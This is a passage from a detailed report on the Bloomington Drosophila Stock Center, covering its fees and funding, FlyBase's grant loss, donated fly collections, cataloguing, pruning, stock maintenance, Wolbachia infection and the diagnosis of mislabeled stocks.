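The NIH grant most likely explains how the Center still paid its bills. If all of its costs came from keeping flies alive, a stock with six orders would cover its whole cost, and a stock with 3.7 orders would cover 3.7/6, or 62%. Bilder and Irvine report a higher figure, with fees covering 75%. But the calculation leaves out the cost of preparing and packing samples, which the Center saves when nobody orders a stock.

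Let *p* be the average fee for a sample, *c* the cost of preparing and sending one, and *K* the cost of keeping a stock for a year. The two conditions are:

- break-even at six orders: 6*p* = *K* + 6*c*
- fees covering 75% of costs at 3.7 orders: 3.7*p* = 0.75 × (*K* + 3.7*c*)

Together they give *c* ≈ 0.46*p* and *K* ≈ 3.2*p*, so the figures agree if sending a sample costs the Center a little under half the average fee and keeping a stock for a year costs a little over three fees. Both costs are believable, since people set up fresh vials by hand. If these estimates are right, the Center loses money on the average stock, and the federal grant makes up the difference.

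The managers might instead have already counted the grant when they arrived at six. The Center would then have been losing money in 2016, which is hard to reconcile with Bilder and Irvine's judgment that the existing stock centers were in reasonably good financial condition. Six is also only a rule of thumb, because in 2017 the Center earned $17 per sample from a laboratory that ordered one stock and $3.50 from a laboratory that had already ordered a hundred.

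The average number of samples shipped per stock has fallen because the collection grew faster than orders. The Center shipped 6.1 samples for every stock it held in 1997 and 6.7 in the year of the 165,300 requests. By 2017, when Kaufman counted nearly 68,000 stocks and 218,429 samples, the average was down to 3.2. The Center had added about 9,000 stocks in roughly a year but sent out only about 1,400 more samples. Each new stock adds a permanent cost, and it adds no income if researchers order it in place of an older one. This is the financial reason for pruning, the Center's word for removing seldom-used stocks, and a reason to expect prices to keep rising if the collection keeps growing.

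### Vienna's prices

The Vienna Drosophila Resource Center has nearly the same division between public money and fees. It specializes in RNAi lines, which reduce the activity of a chosen gene when crossed with a driver line. According to the center's *Resource/Service Fees*, Austrian public funding covers about 25% of its running costs and users pay the rest. Austria accounts for less than 2% of its use, the United States for about 40%, and the rest of Europe for another 40%.

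Umeå was also a center in a small country that served laboratories everywhere. Vienna charges those laboratories directly and accepts only Visa or Mastercard for orders of up to 300 lines. Card payments avoid most of the bank charges and paperwork that made Umeå's attempt to charge for each stock fail, but they exclude laboratories whose institutions don't allow them, unless the staff can arrange another way to pay.

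Vienna is much more expensive than Bloomington for small orders. From January 2025 it charged €95 for the first item, €76 each for the next four, €49 each up to the twentieth, €21.50 each up to the hundredth and €11.50 each up to the three-hundredth. Five stocks cost €399 there and $144 at Bloomington, when a euro was worth slightly more than a dollar. For 150 stocks the difference is proportionally smaller, €3,429 against $2,295.

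Vienna also calculates the discount separately for each order. A laboratory that orders five stocks ten times a year would pay €3,990 in Vienna. At Bloomington, where the discount builds up through the year, the same fifty stocks would cost $945 before handling and postage. Vienna's subsidy covers a slightly larger share of its costs, so its higher prices probably reflect higher costs per stock sold. Bilder and Irvine warn that high prices can keep researchers from using some collections.

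### FlyBase loses its grant

FlyBase, which the Center's catalogue depends on, had a very different budget. The National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the NIH, had supported it since 1992 through a grant to Harvard University. In April 2024 the institute renewed the grant until January 2029. The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, put the grant's value at $2 million a year. According to The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations*, the grant made up about 90% of FlyBase's funding and paid about 16 people.

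In May 2025 the US government canceled billions of dollars in grants to Harvard, including the FlyBase grant, alleging that the university had failed to confront racial discrimination and antisemitic harassment on its campus. Norbert Perrimon, the Harvard geneticist who led the FlyBase grant, told The Transmitter that FlyBase was in trouble only "because the grant is being channeled through Harvard." The FlyBase teams at Indiana University and the University of Cambridge were funded through subawards from the same grant, so they lost their money too.

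FlyBase had started collecting voluntary user fees a few years earlier, but the team had reported them as supplementary income on the Harvard grant, so the government froze them too. User fees protect an organization against losing a grant only if it keeps them in a separate account.

According to an open letter FlyBase (2025) published that summer, Harvard had paid its FlyBase staff since May but then refused to continue and laid off all eight, four of them full-time. Their last days fell between August and mid-October. A curator at the University of New Mexico was also leaving. The Cambridge team had enough money for one to two years from European fly researchers, the Wellcome Trust and its own university.

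The Indiana team had secured one year of funding, partly from Thomas Kaufman's reserve funds and partly from a supplement that the NIH's Office of Research Infrastructure Programs gave to the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center. The NIH could give the supplement because the cancellation at Harvard did not affect the Center's own grant, which came from a different part of the NIH and went to a different university.

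The Center had a financial interest in the outcome because researchers often find its stocks through FlyBase. If FlyBase stopped adding new information, the Center could still sell its older stocks, but researchers would have more trouble finding the new ones. Because fees covered 80% of the Center's costs, that would eventually reduce its income.

By October 2025 the American FlyBase teams had raised about $150,000, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*. Together with the money raised in England, this was enough to keep the remaining staff for at least a year. In its October update, FlyBase (2025) thanked its main supporters, including the Center, Kaufman, the Wellcome Trust and a foundation called The Navigation Fund. A federal judge had ruled in September that canceling Harvard's funding was unconstitutional, and the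 government had since restored most of it, but Perrimon had heard nothing about the FlyBase grant.

In March 2026, FlyBase (2026) announced that the genome institute had restored funding for the American teams but not the subaward to Cambridge, whose curators read new papers and enter the findings in the database. Virtual Fly Brain, which maps the fly's nervous system and takes much of its data from FlyBase, points out in *FlyBase Funding* (2026) that curation is the part now at risk. FlyBase was still publishing new releases in June 2026.

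The Cambridge team is asking laboratories everywhere for an annual contribution. On a page last edited in July 2026, FlyBase suggests $250 per fly researcher. A laboratory with eight researchers would pay $2,000, about the price of 118 stocks from Bloomington. The team warns that without enough contributions, FlyBase will stay frozen and gradually become less useful. The NIH Office of Research Infrastructure Programs' *Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center at Indiana University* counts over 7,800 users of the Center. If each paid $250, the total would be about $1.95 million a year, almost as much as the whole Harvard grant, and Cambridge needs only part of that.

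The Center's experience in the 1990s suggests that most of them will not pay, and FlyBase has no easy way to make them, since its pages are free to read. It could require a subscription, but that would make sense only if turning readers away did little harm, because FlyBase can serve each extra reader for almost nothing. By contrast, each extra vial costs the Center money, so a fee discourages orders that are worth less than they cost. Curation therefore seems a much better candidate for a grant than for user fees.

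### What fees do well and badly

With fees, the money for the people who fill orders rises with the number of orders, which was not true of the 1994 grant. Fees also give the managers evidence about which stocks people want. A researcher might ask a center to keep a stock just in case, but somebody who pays $28.80 for it very likely intends to use it.

Fees also make the Center less dependent on any one sponsor. FlyBase got about 90% of its money from one grant and nearly shut down when that grant ended, whereas the Center gets about 80% of its money from laboratories in dozens of countries. Losing its NIH grant would still hurt the Center, because that grant is the main support for its scientists. Many of the laboratories also pay their fees out of NIH grants, so a general cut in American research funding would reduce both the Center's grant and its orders.

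Laboratories that order few stocks pay more for each one. In 2025, a laboratory that ordered a single stock paid $28.80, and one that ordered 150 paid an average of $15.30 per stock. Part of this difference is reasonable, because small orders take more work per vial. But laboratories that order few stocks often have little money, and foreign laboratories also pay more for handling and postage. The Center's price list includes volume discounts but no discounts based on need, though it could offer them. The Fungal Genetics Stock Center's *2018 FGSC fee and shipping information* (2018) allowed that collection to waive part of its fees for researchers without funding. At Bloomington, a waiver would require either a larger grant or higher prices for everyone else.

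Rarely ordered stocks are harder to fund through user fees, because fee income depends on how many people order a stock in a given year, not on how badly they need it. A large collection can use income from popular stocks to subsidize rare ones, but a collection made up mostly of rarely ordered stocks can't. Bilder and Irvine found that money had become a problem for centers with fewer users, particularly those that keep species of *Drosophila* other than *melanogaster*. Ecologists and evolutionary biologists value these flies highly, but too few of them place orders to cover the cost.

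In June 2026, Indiana University announced a $500,000 gift from Lawrence Washington, Matthews's widower, for a permanent endowment in her name. The endowment gives the Center a small source of income that doesn't depend on orders or grant renewals. University endowments usually pay out 4% to 5% of their value each year, which would be about $22,500 here. The Center spends roughly $60 a year on each of its 93,000 stocks, counting all its costs, so the payout would cover fewer than 400 of them.

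## Choosing, naming and discarding stocks as the collection grew

The Center's collection has grown about fifteenfold since 1997. Most of the growth came after 2009, much of it in batches of several thousand stocks from a single donor.

| | Stocks held | Samples sent in a year | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 6,234 | 38,147 | – |
| around 2009 | 21,600 to 27,000 | 160,000 to 165,000 | – |
| around 2014 | 52,684 | about 204,000 | over 2,700 research groups, 55 countries |
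| 2016 | 59,000 | 217,000 | 6,800 registered users in 3,300 laboratories, 66 countries |
| 2017 | nearly 68,000 | 218,429 | 2,018 laboratories that ordered, 66 countries |
| 2026 | about 93,000 | – | over 7,800 users at nearly 2,000 institutions |

The 2009 row gives ranges because the collection was growing quickly and few of the counts have exact dates. The lowest figure, 21,600, comes from an undated grant abstract on Grantome. The 52,684 figure comes from Grantome's record of the last joint award, which probably ended in 2014.

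Registered users are a poor guide to demand. Bilder and Irvine counted 3,300 laboratories with registered users in 2016, but a fact sheet from the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center shows that only 2,018 laboratories received flies in 2017. Roughly four in ten registered laboratories therefore ordered nothing that year, and the rest averaged about 108 stocks each. The number of users has risen since then, but orders have not. Cale Whitworth, one of the Center's scientists, said in March 2024 that shipments had been falling in recent years and seemed to have leveled off, according to the Fly Board's *Minutes from the 2024 North American Drosophila Board of Directors Meeting* (2024). (The Fly Board is the current name of the National Drosophila Board.)

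### The large donated sets

In a genetic screen, researchers alter the genes of thousands of flies, breed a separate line from each, and look for lines with interesting defects. Funders usually pay for a large screen only if other laboratories can get the flies afterward. Few laboratories can maintain thousands of extra vials of flies for years, so the researchers need a stock center to take the lines.

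Exelixis, a biotechnology company in South San Francisco, made one of the largest sets. The Scientist's *Exelixis releases fruit fly stocks* reports that the company had created 29,000 strains by transposon insertion and released nearly 18,000 of them, with insertions in about half of all known fly genes. Bloomington and Harvard Medical School divided the 2004 release, which was nearly three times the size of Bloomington's whole collection in 1997. Academic researchers could use the flies freely, but researchers at for-profit companies had to buy a license, a condition that Morgan's group had never attached to a stock.

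The Gene Disruption Project aims to provide a mutation in every fly gene. In 2024 it was making 500 to 600 new mutations a year and sending them all to the Center. Researchers can get the newest lines from Hugo Bellen's laboratory at Baylor College of Medicine until Bloomington has them. The Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project lists several published sets of Gene Disruption Project insertions that are now at Bloomington. The Gene Disruption Project's current method inserts the gene for GAL4 into the target gene. This stops the target gene from working and makes GAL4 wherever that gene would have been active, so the same stock is both a mutant and a driver line.

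The Transgenic RNAi Project at Harvard gave the Center another of its largest sets. Bilder and Irvine report that by 2017 RNAi lines existed for about 98% of fly genes, counting all suppliers, and that 90% of genes had more than one. Much of this duplication is deliberate, because perhaps 15% of the lines don't work and some also reduce the activity of the wrong gene. Nobody can tell in advance which will fail, so a careful researcher tries two or three.

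In October 2017, the Center announced that it had more than 7,000 split-GAL4 lines from the Janelia Research Campus, a neuroscience institute in Virginia (Fly Research Portal, *BDSC offering the split-Gal4 collection donated by the HHMI Janelia Research Campus*, 2017). Each line makes only half of the GAL4 protein, either the part that binds DNA or the part that activates genes, and neither half works alone. When a researcher crosses a line of each kind, the halves join in the cells that make both, and only those cells switch on the UAS gene. This can narrow a driver from hundreds of nerve cells to a handful. If the 7,000 lines were evenly divided between the two kinds, they would allow over twelve million pairs, although many pairs would have no cells in common.

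The Janelia gift explains most of the increase of about 9,000 stocks between 2016 and 2017. Janelia later gave the Center some money and about 3,500 more stocks that already combine two halves of GAL4. By July 2024 the Center had more than 8,700 stocks with complete GAL4, about 7,800 with one half and the 3,500 combinations (Zheng 2024, *An Introductory Guide to Using Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center and FlyBase*). Together these make up about 20,000 stocks, more than a fifth of the collection.

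Older kinds of stock have become a smaller share of the collection. In the early 1990s, rearranged chromosomes made up about 36% of it, according to the National Science Foundation. By the time the collection reached 21,600 stocks, they made up 9% of its distinct genetic components. The first figure counts stocks and the second counts components, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it.

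### Which stocks the Center accepts

According to its *Mission Statement*, the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center provides documented stocks "of broad value to current research" and preserves documented strains "with clear future value". The NIH lists the kinds of strain the Center favors, including balancers, drivers, RNAi and guide-RNA lines (for cutting a chosen gene with CRISPR), fully sequenced wild-type strains, and flies that carry human genes. Nearly all of these are tools for many different experiments.

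Most donors offer stocks they made for their own research. In 2016, 98 donors at 63 organizations gave 2,600 stocks, an average of about 27 each. Bilder and Irvine write that the Center also encourages researchers to send well-documented null alleles, which are mutations that completely abolish a gene's function, for genes that have none in the collection.

The managers then judge whether enough people will order the stock, which needs about six orders a year to pay for itself. They are wary of uncharacterized lines, in which nobody has identified the changes to the DNA. One screen can produce 150,000 lines, over one and a half times the present collection. Even at half the Center's average cost of $60 a year per stock, keeping them all would cost $4.5 million a year, about four-fifths of what the Center now spends on everything. Few people would order the flies, because a researcher looking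 for a mutation in a particular gene could not tell which lines had one. The Exelixis and Gene Disruption Project lines were much easier to accept because their makers had mapped the insertions.

Judging future demand is hard. The Center's fact sheet lists its most popular stock for each year from 2013 to 2017. In 2013 it was a line that makes GCaMP6s, a protein that glows more brightly when a nerve cell is active. In 2014 it was a source of Cas9, the enzyme that cuts DNA in CRISPR. Neither tool had been available in flies in 2010. But the most popular stock in both 2015 and 2017 was elav-GAL4, an old driver line for nerve cells, so a manager could not have predicted demand well simply by favoring new tools.

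A scientific advisory board advises the Center on which stocks to take and drop, on fees, and on coordination with other collections. Its chair has a non-voting seat on the Fly Board, and FlyBase's *Fly Board* lists Hugo Bellen in that seat for 2024–25. Bellen was already presenting the advisory board's report at the Fly Board's 2004 meeting, according to the agenda on FlyBase. One of the Center's largest donors has therefore advised it on acquisitions for at least twenty years. This is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who make thousands of stocks also know most about what a collection needs, but it means the advisory board's advice isn't wholly independent of the donors.

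### From a donor's label to a catalogue entry

Once the Center has agreed to take a stock, its scientists have to agree on a name with FlyBase. Zheng, one of those scientists, describes the procedure. The donor sends the genotype and any papers about it, and the scientists check whether FlyBase's curators have already assigned symbols to the mutations and insertions in those papers. If so, the scientists copy the FlyBase identifier for each part of the genotype into the Center's database, so the new record links to FlyBase as soon as it goes online. If the curators have not read the paper yet, the Center asks them to. If the donor has not published anything, the Center sends FlyBase the donor's account of how the mutation arose, where it is on the chromosome and what it does. The new parts then usually get identifiers in the next FlyBase release.

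The Center relies on FlyBase's literature curators to read papers and supply the symbols and links for its stock records. Without them, Center scientists would have to invent symbols themselves or publish records with no links, which is one reason the Cambridge team's uncertain funding matters to the Center.

For a large set of stocks, the discussion about names often starts before the donor's paper comes out. Geneticists dislike giving up their own symbols, so the laboratory would like to keep the names it already uses. FlyBase wants names that follow its rules for similar constructs, and the Center wants names short enough to fit on a vial label.

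Agreed names can go out of date because FlyBase changes its symbols. The gene long called *Tor*, for example, is now *mTor*, to distinguish it from *torso*, whose symbol is *tor*. At each FlyBase release, the Center breaks the genotypes of all its stocks into their parts, compares every part with FlyBase's current symbols and corrects those that no longer match. Mid-America fell behind on this work, but the Center can do it for 93,000 stocks because software makes the comparison and people handle only the mismatches.

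Each stock also gets a number. Number 24923 has the genotype *w*¹¹¹⁸; *Df(3L)BSC419/TM6C, Sb*¹ *cu*¹. Semicolons separate chromosomes, and a slash separates the two copies of one chromosome. The first term is a mutation on the X chromosome that turns the eyes white. One copy of the third chromosome lacks a segment of its left arm. The other is a balancer, *TM6C*, which carries *Sb*, a dominant marker for short bristles. According to SciCrunch's *Resource Summary Report* (2025), the donor was Kevin Cook of the Center, and the missing segment affects more than thirty genes.

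The rest of the record describes what the stock is for. The Center stores each part of a genotype separately, along with the gene it affects, the type of mutation, its position, its use and the paper that first described it. This lets the database build web pages automatically, such as a table of every driver line or every fluorescent marker.

Zheng's examples show how much search results depend on the notes about each stock's use. A search for "mitophagy", the process by which cells recycle damaged mitochondria, finds five stocks, because somebody described them as mitophagy reporters. A search for "inflammation" finds nothing, although the Center has thousands of stocks with altered immune genes. "Circadian" finds 20 stocks, but starting from FlyBase's list of genes involved in daily rhythms leads to 3,585.

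The longer list is not necessarily better. Geneticists have used *ebony*, a mutation that darkens the body, as a visible marker since 1923, but researchers found only much later that the gene also affects daily rhythms. The Center has 782 stocks with *ebony* mutations, and most are probably useless for studying rhythms because the mutation is there only to help people sort flies. Zheng therefore advises checking such lists by hand. The notes depend on what the donor says when a stock arrives, and nobody goes back to add uses discovered later.

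Stocks also have a research resource identifier (RRID), a code that researchers put in their papers to show exactly which material they used. The Center is an authorized source of these codes, according to SciCrunch's *Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center*, and the code for the stock above is RRID:BDSC_24923. *GAL4 Drivers Specific for Type Ib and Type Is Motor Neurons* lists 22 Bloomington stocks with their codes, so a reader can order the same flies without interpreting the genotypes. Because the code contains the stock number rather than the genotype, it still works after FlyBase renames a gene. The codes also make it easier to count the papers that used a stock, and the managers use such counts when they decide what to discard.

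### Pruning

In 2017 Bilder and Irvine estimated that the Center's existing quarters had room for perhaps 80,000 stocks. The Center has since found room for 93,000, but it also keeps removing stocks. Roughly once a year the managers publish a list of stocks they think are obsolete, redundant or seldom ordered, and invite objections before removing them.

The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center announced in 2017 that it would cull 1,192 stocks with insertions on the X chromosome that July. Researchers could argue for keeping a stock, or order it and maintain it themselves. The cull covered about 2% of the collection, and about six times as many lines arrived from Janelia later that year.

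A later and larger notice, the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center's *Insertions to Discard*, lists 2,787 insertions with the reason for removing each, and sets 6 December 2024 as the deadline for orders. More than half of the insertions lie between genes. Many are MiMICs, transposons that land at random places in the genome and into which a researcher can later swap other DNA. Others are in or near a gene for which the Center already has a CRIMIC, a similar construct that CRISPR places at a chosen site. This more precise method had made part of the older set unnecessary. Usually the Center also has other insertions for the same gene, in better positions than the one on the list. The MiMICs came from Bellen's own Gene Disruption Project, so his position on the advisory board did not protect its stocks.

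At an average of $60 each, 2,787 stocks would cost about $167,000 a year to keep. Discarding them saves less than that, because the average includes the cost of sending out orders and these stocks had few. Discarding 2% or 3% of the collection at a time can slow the growth of the Center's costs, but it can't offset a gift of 7,000 stocks.

Discarding stocks also takes time. Cook has said that it can be hard to get rid of them, and some donors are attached to flies that took years and a great deal of money to make. The notice lets anyone who wants the flies pay one fee and maintain them from then on, which moves some of the cost of keeping a stock onto the people who value it most. This works well for a laboratory that is using the stock now, but it doesn't help a researcher who will need it years from now and has no reason to read the list today.

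### A library or an archive

In 1993 the NSF brought together curators of living collections from across biology, and Matthews co-wrote a report on the meeting. The report compared collections of seeds and other germplasm to archives, and genetic stock centers to libraries. An archive is meant to be complete and permanent. Its curators keep items for needs nobody can yet foresee, and each item matters because it is unique. A library is a working collection, whose curators add what readers want and discard what they no longer use, on the understanding that another copy exists or somebody could make one.

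Matthews ran Bloomington as a library rather than an archive, and the main argument for doing so is cost. A seed bank spends most of its money collecting and freezing seeds, which are then cheap to store, but a fly stock costs nearly as much to keep in its fiftieth year as in its first. Keeping stocks that nobody orders leaves the Center less money for new ones. It also makes the catalogue more crowded and harder to use. Mid-America was closer to an archive, and hardly anyone objected when Matthews turned down more than half of its stocks.

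The argument for an archive is that curators are bad at predicting what will matter. The *ebony* mutation, for example, survived for decades before anyone connected it with daily rhythms, because its dark color made it useful for something else. For most of that time, few people would have ordered a mutation with the same effect on rhythms but no visible effect on color, and a manager who ran the collection like a library could reasonably have discarded it.

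The Center's policy leaves some room for this. Its 2019 grant abstract on Grantome lists "preserving specialty genotypes with exceptional characteristics" among its goals, which is an archive's job. Some of its recent gifts also fit an archive better than a library. One is the *Drosophila melanogaster* Genetic Reference Panel, a set of sequenced inbred lines descended from wild females caught in Raleigh, North Carolina. Nobody could catch the same flies again, but a library would keep these lines too, because researchers have used them in more than 125 studies. The Center's policy doesn't protect the stocks that only an archive would save, which are those with no users and no obvious future use.

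The loss from discarding a stock depends on how the stock was made. If somebody built it by putting a known piece of DNA at a known place, another laboratory can rebuild it from the record, at some expense. Both pruning notices above concern insertions, which are mostly of this kind, so they put at risk little that a laboratory could not replace. Even then, the new flies would differ from the old ones elsewhere in their DNA, so a researcher could not repeat a published experiment with exactly the same animals. There may be no instructions for rebuilding a complicated rearrangement that X-rays produced by chance, or an old mutation that nobody has traced to a DNA sequence.

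The library model also assumes that other copies exist, but a manager can't be sure of that because donors discard stocks too. In 2022 the Center warned on its news page that Janelia was about to cull many of its own GAL4 stocks, along with lines for a similar system called lexA, and urged readers to ask soon for any they needed. Each manager may reasonably assume that somebody else still has a stock, so the last copy can be lost without anyone having decided to end the line.

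Some genes have apparently been lost in this way. In 2024 Cook told the Fly Board that a committee had recommended new names for 42 fly genes whose existing names might cause offense. Researchers knew 25 of the 42 only from mutations, and the Fly Board minutes describe those genes as "basically extinct". Their names and descriptions are still in the literature, but without a living fly that carries the mutation, a geneticist can't find out which stretch of DNA the name referred to.

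## Keeping stocks alive and true to their labels

Stocks that survive pruning can still die out, or stay healthy but gradually stop matching their labels. Around 2019 the Center had about 55 stock keepers working to keep stocks alive and three or four scientists investigating label mismatches.

### Fresh food every two weeks

The Center keeps its flies at 22 °C. Its guide to fly care gives the time from egg to adult as 11 days at that temperature and 9 days at 25 °C, so the cooler room suits a two-week transfer schedule. Fly workers call each transfer flipping. The stock keeper taps the old vial on a pad to knock the flies away from the plug, removes the plug, turns the vial upside down over a fresh one and taps the adults into it.

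The keeper bundles each stock's two or more glass vials with elastic bands and, at every transfer, moves a large laminated label from the old vials to the new. The guide advises against writing out the genotype each time, because that takes longer than moving a label and can introduce copying errors. It also warns against labels that show only a stock number, because the number may mean nothing to whoever inherits the flies.

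The Center also keeps a backup of each stock away from the main collection. In 2019 the backups were in the basement of the same building, and the managers planned to move them to a building off the main campus. Backups in the basement protect against a broken thermostat or a bad batch of food upstairs, but a fire could destroy both sets.

Each keeper looks after the same trays every cycle, and the most experienced keepers look after the weakest stocks. Janelia uses robots to transfer its flies to fresh vials. Staff at the Center accept that robots are efficient, but they want a trained person to look at every stock when it is transferred, since some mutants barely survive even in a laboratory vial.

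If every stock has a main copy and a backup, and a keeper moves each copy to one fresh vial 26 times a year, 93,000 stocks need 93,000 × 2 × 26 = 4,836,000 vials a year. Three of the Center's own counts can be used to check this method for earlier years. The Center's fact sheet (2018) gives the number of food vials used each month, and its *A Salute to BDSC Support Staff* (2020) gives the number that the university's dishwashers cleaned. Its *Our Amazing Stockkeepers* reports that the staff were caring for 151,158 "independently maintained" strains in 2020, which is about twice the size of the collection and so presumably counts the backups separately.

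| | Copies to feed | Vials a month, by calculation | Vials a month, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 136,000 | 295,000 | 294,000 |
| 2020 | 151,158 | 328,000 | over 330,000 |
| 2026 | 186,000 | 403,000 | – |

The 2018 figures are so close that the Center may have made the same calculation. The 2020 figure is better evidence because it counts washed vials. It comes to about four million a year, and the kitchen was making more than 200 gallons of food a week to fill them.

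Most stock keepers at the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center work part-time. In 2019, 55 people filled the equivalent of 22 full-time jobs. With some 70,000 stocks, a full-time keeper therefore had to flip about 640 vials every working day, besides setting up orders, packing boxes and training newcomers. The stock-keeping staff grew from 52 people in 2018 to 83 in 2024, faster than the collection, though a head count of part-time workers is a poor measure of hours worked.

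Dozens of employees came in every day to tend the flies through the pandemic lockdown (Giaimo, *Fruit Flies Are Essential to Science*, 2020). The directors also prepared an emergency plan to keep most of the flies alive with only eight people (Minneapolis Star Tribune, *Fruit flies and the people who care for them*, 2020).

Eight people could probably have kept the stocks alive by giving up the backups and transferring the flies less often. The care guide allows up to 30 days between transfers at room temperature. With one vial for each of about 75,000 stocks, transferred every 30 days, each person would have handled a little over 300 vials a day, half the normal load. But without backups, the center would have lost a stock whenever its vial failed.

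### Flies that die in the mail

The Center closes its order list every Monday and Thursday and ships three or four days later. Staff put about 15 to 20 adults of each stock into a plastic vial with food. The adults often die on the way, but eggs and larvae are hardier and can start a new culture. In its answers to common questions, the Center asks customers to wait a few days for larvae before reporting a loss.

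If nothing hatches, the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center will replace the stock once, without charging for the stock or handling, if the laboratory asks within six weeks of the shipping date. The laboratory usually pays the carrier again, and if the replacement dies too, another costs the normal price. The Center's *Order Fulfillment* calls this sharing the risk. Extreme weather, customs delays and inherently weak stocks cause most of the losses. Customers can pay $15 a box for insulation, but the Center's data show no significant effect on survival.

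The terms became stricter in 2024 because losses by ordinary mail had been rising. The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center's *Change in shipping and DOA policies* announced that from 2 October only customers who chose an overnight courier within the United States, or an international courier, would get free replacements. This is a sensible way to discourage the shipping methods that kill the most flies, but a laboratory that uses the post to save money bears the whole risk of loss.

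### How a stock stops matching its label

Some problems are easy to see, such as mites that eat fly eggs or compete with larvae for food, mold that grows over the surface of the food, and some bacteria that produce mucus that traps larvae. The Center lines its trays with cloth treated with a mite repellent. Its guide tells laboratories to quarantine every new stock for at least two generations and to keep inspecting the original vial for about 20 days. Staff should freeze or sterilize an infested culture at once if they can get a clean replacement. If they can't, they can move the adults to fresh food every day for about a week and keep only the last vial.

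Genetic faults are harder to see. The simplest is contamination by a stray fly. A single mated female in the wrong vial can introduce normal chromosomes, which will spread if their carriers are healthier than the mutants. In a balanced stock, the keeper may notice because flies without the balancer's marker start to appear, but in a wild-type stock, whose flies have no deliberate mutations, the newcomers look the same as the other flies.

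Balancers can also be lost by accident from stocks in which two copies of the mutation do little harm and only some of the flies carry the balancer. A stock can also come to depend on a balancer it once bred without. The chromosome opposite the balancer can pick up harmful mutations, because flies with one normal copy of each gene survive them, and eventually there may be no flies that can live with two copies of that chromosome.

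Stocks can lose inserted genes, and unusual chromosomes can break down. In an attached-X stock, for example, two X chromosomes are joined end to end so that a mother passes both to the same egg. They sometimes separate into ordinary X chromosomes, and the stock loses the trait that identified it. Other faults arise before the flies reach Bloomington. Kahsai, Millburn and Cook note in *Phenotypes Associated with Second Chromosome P Element Insertions in Drosophila melanogaster* that chromosomes with P elements tend to have many background mutations, because the elements jump in and out of other places while researchers are making the insertions. Cook and Kahsai work at the Center, which has taken in thousands of stocks with P elements.

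New mutations also build up in stocks that nobody has mishandled. At about 26 generations a year, a stock that came from Caltech in 1987 has been through roughly 1,000 generations in Bloomington. Suppose a vial has *N* breeding flies, which carry 2*N* sets of chromosomes, and each set gains on average *u* new harmless mutations per generation. The vial then gains 2*Nu* mutations per generation. Each has a 1/(2*N*) chance of spreading by luck to every fly, so on average 2*Nu* × 1/(2*N*) = *u* mutations become permanent per generation, however many flies there are.

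After 1,000 generations the stock therefore has about 1,000*u* permanent changes, and bigger vials would not have slowed this. Bigger vials do help against mildly harmful mutations, which selection removes from a large population but which can spread by chance among twenty flies. The main copy and the backup also change separately, so if nobody restarts one from the other, they end up differing by about twice as many mutations as either has gained.

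One such hidden change occurred in Canton-S, a standard wild-type strain that many laboratories use for comparison. Panin's group at Texas A&M University noticed major abnormalities in the light-sensing cells of Canton-S flies from Bloomington while studying a mutant under the electron microscope. The flies had no *Wolbachia*, a common bacterial infection, or other microbes that the antibiotic tetracycline kills. The defect disappeared when the group crossed the flies to other stocks, so its cause was genetic. Researchers would have had no reason to suspect the strain unless they looked at those cells, and even then they might have blamed the mutation they were studying for a defect that the control flies also had.

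### Wolbachia

The bacterium *Wolbachia* lives inside the cells of many insects and passes from mother to offspring through the eggs. In various species it spreads by killing males, turning them into females, letting females reproduce without mating, or making the sperm of infected males incompatible with the eggs of uninfected females. Clark, Anderson and colleagues (2005), in *Widespread prevalence of Wolbachia in laboratory stocks*, surveyed the Center's collection and found that about 30% of the stocks were infected. They found the bacteria in many organs besides the reproductive ones, at levels that varied widely within and between tissues.

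This matters most when an experiment compares two crosses. If the mothers of the mutant flies come from an infected stock and the mothers of the control flies do not, the two groups of offspring differ in infection as well as in the gene under study. It is harder to say how much difference the infection makes. *Wolbachia* infects 108 of the 205 lines in the *Drosophila melanogaster* Genetic Reference Panel, according to *The Genetic Architecture of Natural Variation in Recombination Rate in Drosophila melanogaster*. In that study, infected lines had a different rate of crossing-over in one stretch of the X chromosome but not in a stretch of the third chromosome. Earlier work on Canton-S found no effect in part of the same stretch of the X, but it used fewer flies and a single strain, so it may have missed a small effect.

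The 30% figure is more than twenty years old. The Center held at most 27,000 stocks around 2009, so well over two-thirds of the present 93,000 arrived after the survey. The true infected share could be higher. The Center's *Stocks with Defined Wolbachia Strains* reports that every tested RNAi stock from the Transgenic RNAi Project was infected, and those stocks are among the Center's largest sets.

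The Center has not tested its stocks for *Wolbachia*. Staff add a comment to a stock's record when a user reports a result, but researchers have to test most stocks themselves. Testing matters because copies of the same strain can differ in whether they are infected. In the strain used for the reference sequence of the fly genome, both the original stock and Bloomington's copy, number 2057, carry *Wolbachia*, but the copy that the genome project sequenced had apparently lost it.

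### From complaint to diagnosis

The Center's staff mostly check a stock's visible traits only once, when it arrives. After that, the keepers look at its health every two weeks and can see from the labels of balanced stocks which markers to expect, but nobody routinely confirms that the mutation or insertion is still there. The Center advises users to examine every new stock themselves, and an investigation often begins when a user reports that the flies don't match the label.

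Scientists with doctoral or postdoctoral training then examine the flies under a microscope and set up test crosses. They mate flies from the suspect stock with flies whose genes they know and check whether the offspring inherit the markers in the expected proportions. For example, stock 24923 has a missing segment opposite the balancer *TM6C*. A scientist could cross it to a stock that has a lethal mutation, *m*, in one of the genes the segment should lack, also opposite a *TM6C* balancer with the short-bristle marker.

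| Egg inherits | Share of eggs | If the segment is missing | If the segment is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| suspect chromosome and *m* | 1/4 | dies | lives, normal bristles |
| suspect chromosome and balancer | 1/4 | lives, short bristles | lives, short bristles |
| *m* and balancer | 1/4 | lives, short bristles | lives, short bristles |
| balancer and balancer | 1/4 | dies | dies |

If the label is correct, every surviving fly has short bristles. If a normal chromosome has replaced the one with the missing segment, a third of the survivors have normal bristles. This cross takes about two weeks and tests one part of the genotype. Many stocks have several parts, and some crosses give an answer only in the second generation, so a full diagnosis can take several weeks.

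When a stock turns out to be wrong, the managers may replace it with its backup or try to rebuild it from other stocks. Occasionally neither works and the stock is lost. A backup helps if the fault arose recently in one copy, but not if the donor sent the wrong flies, since both copies descend from the same vial.

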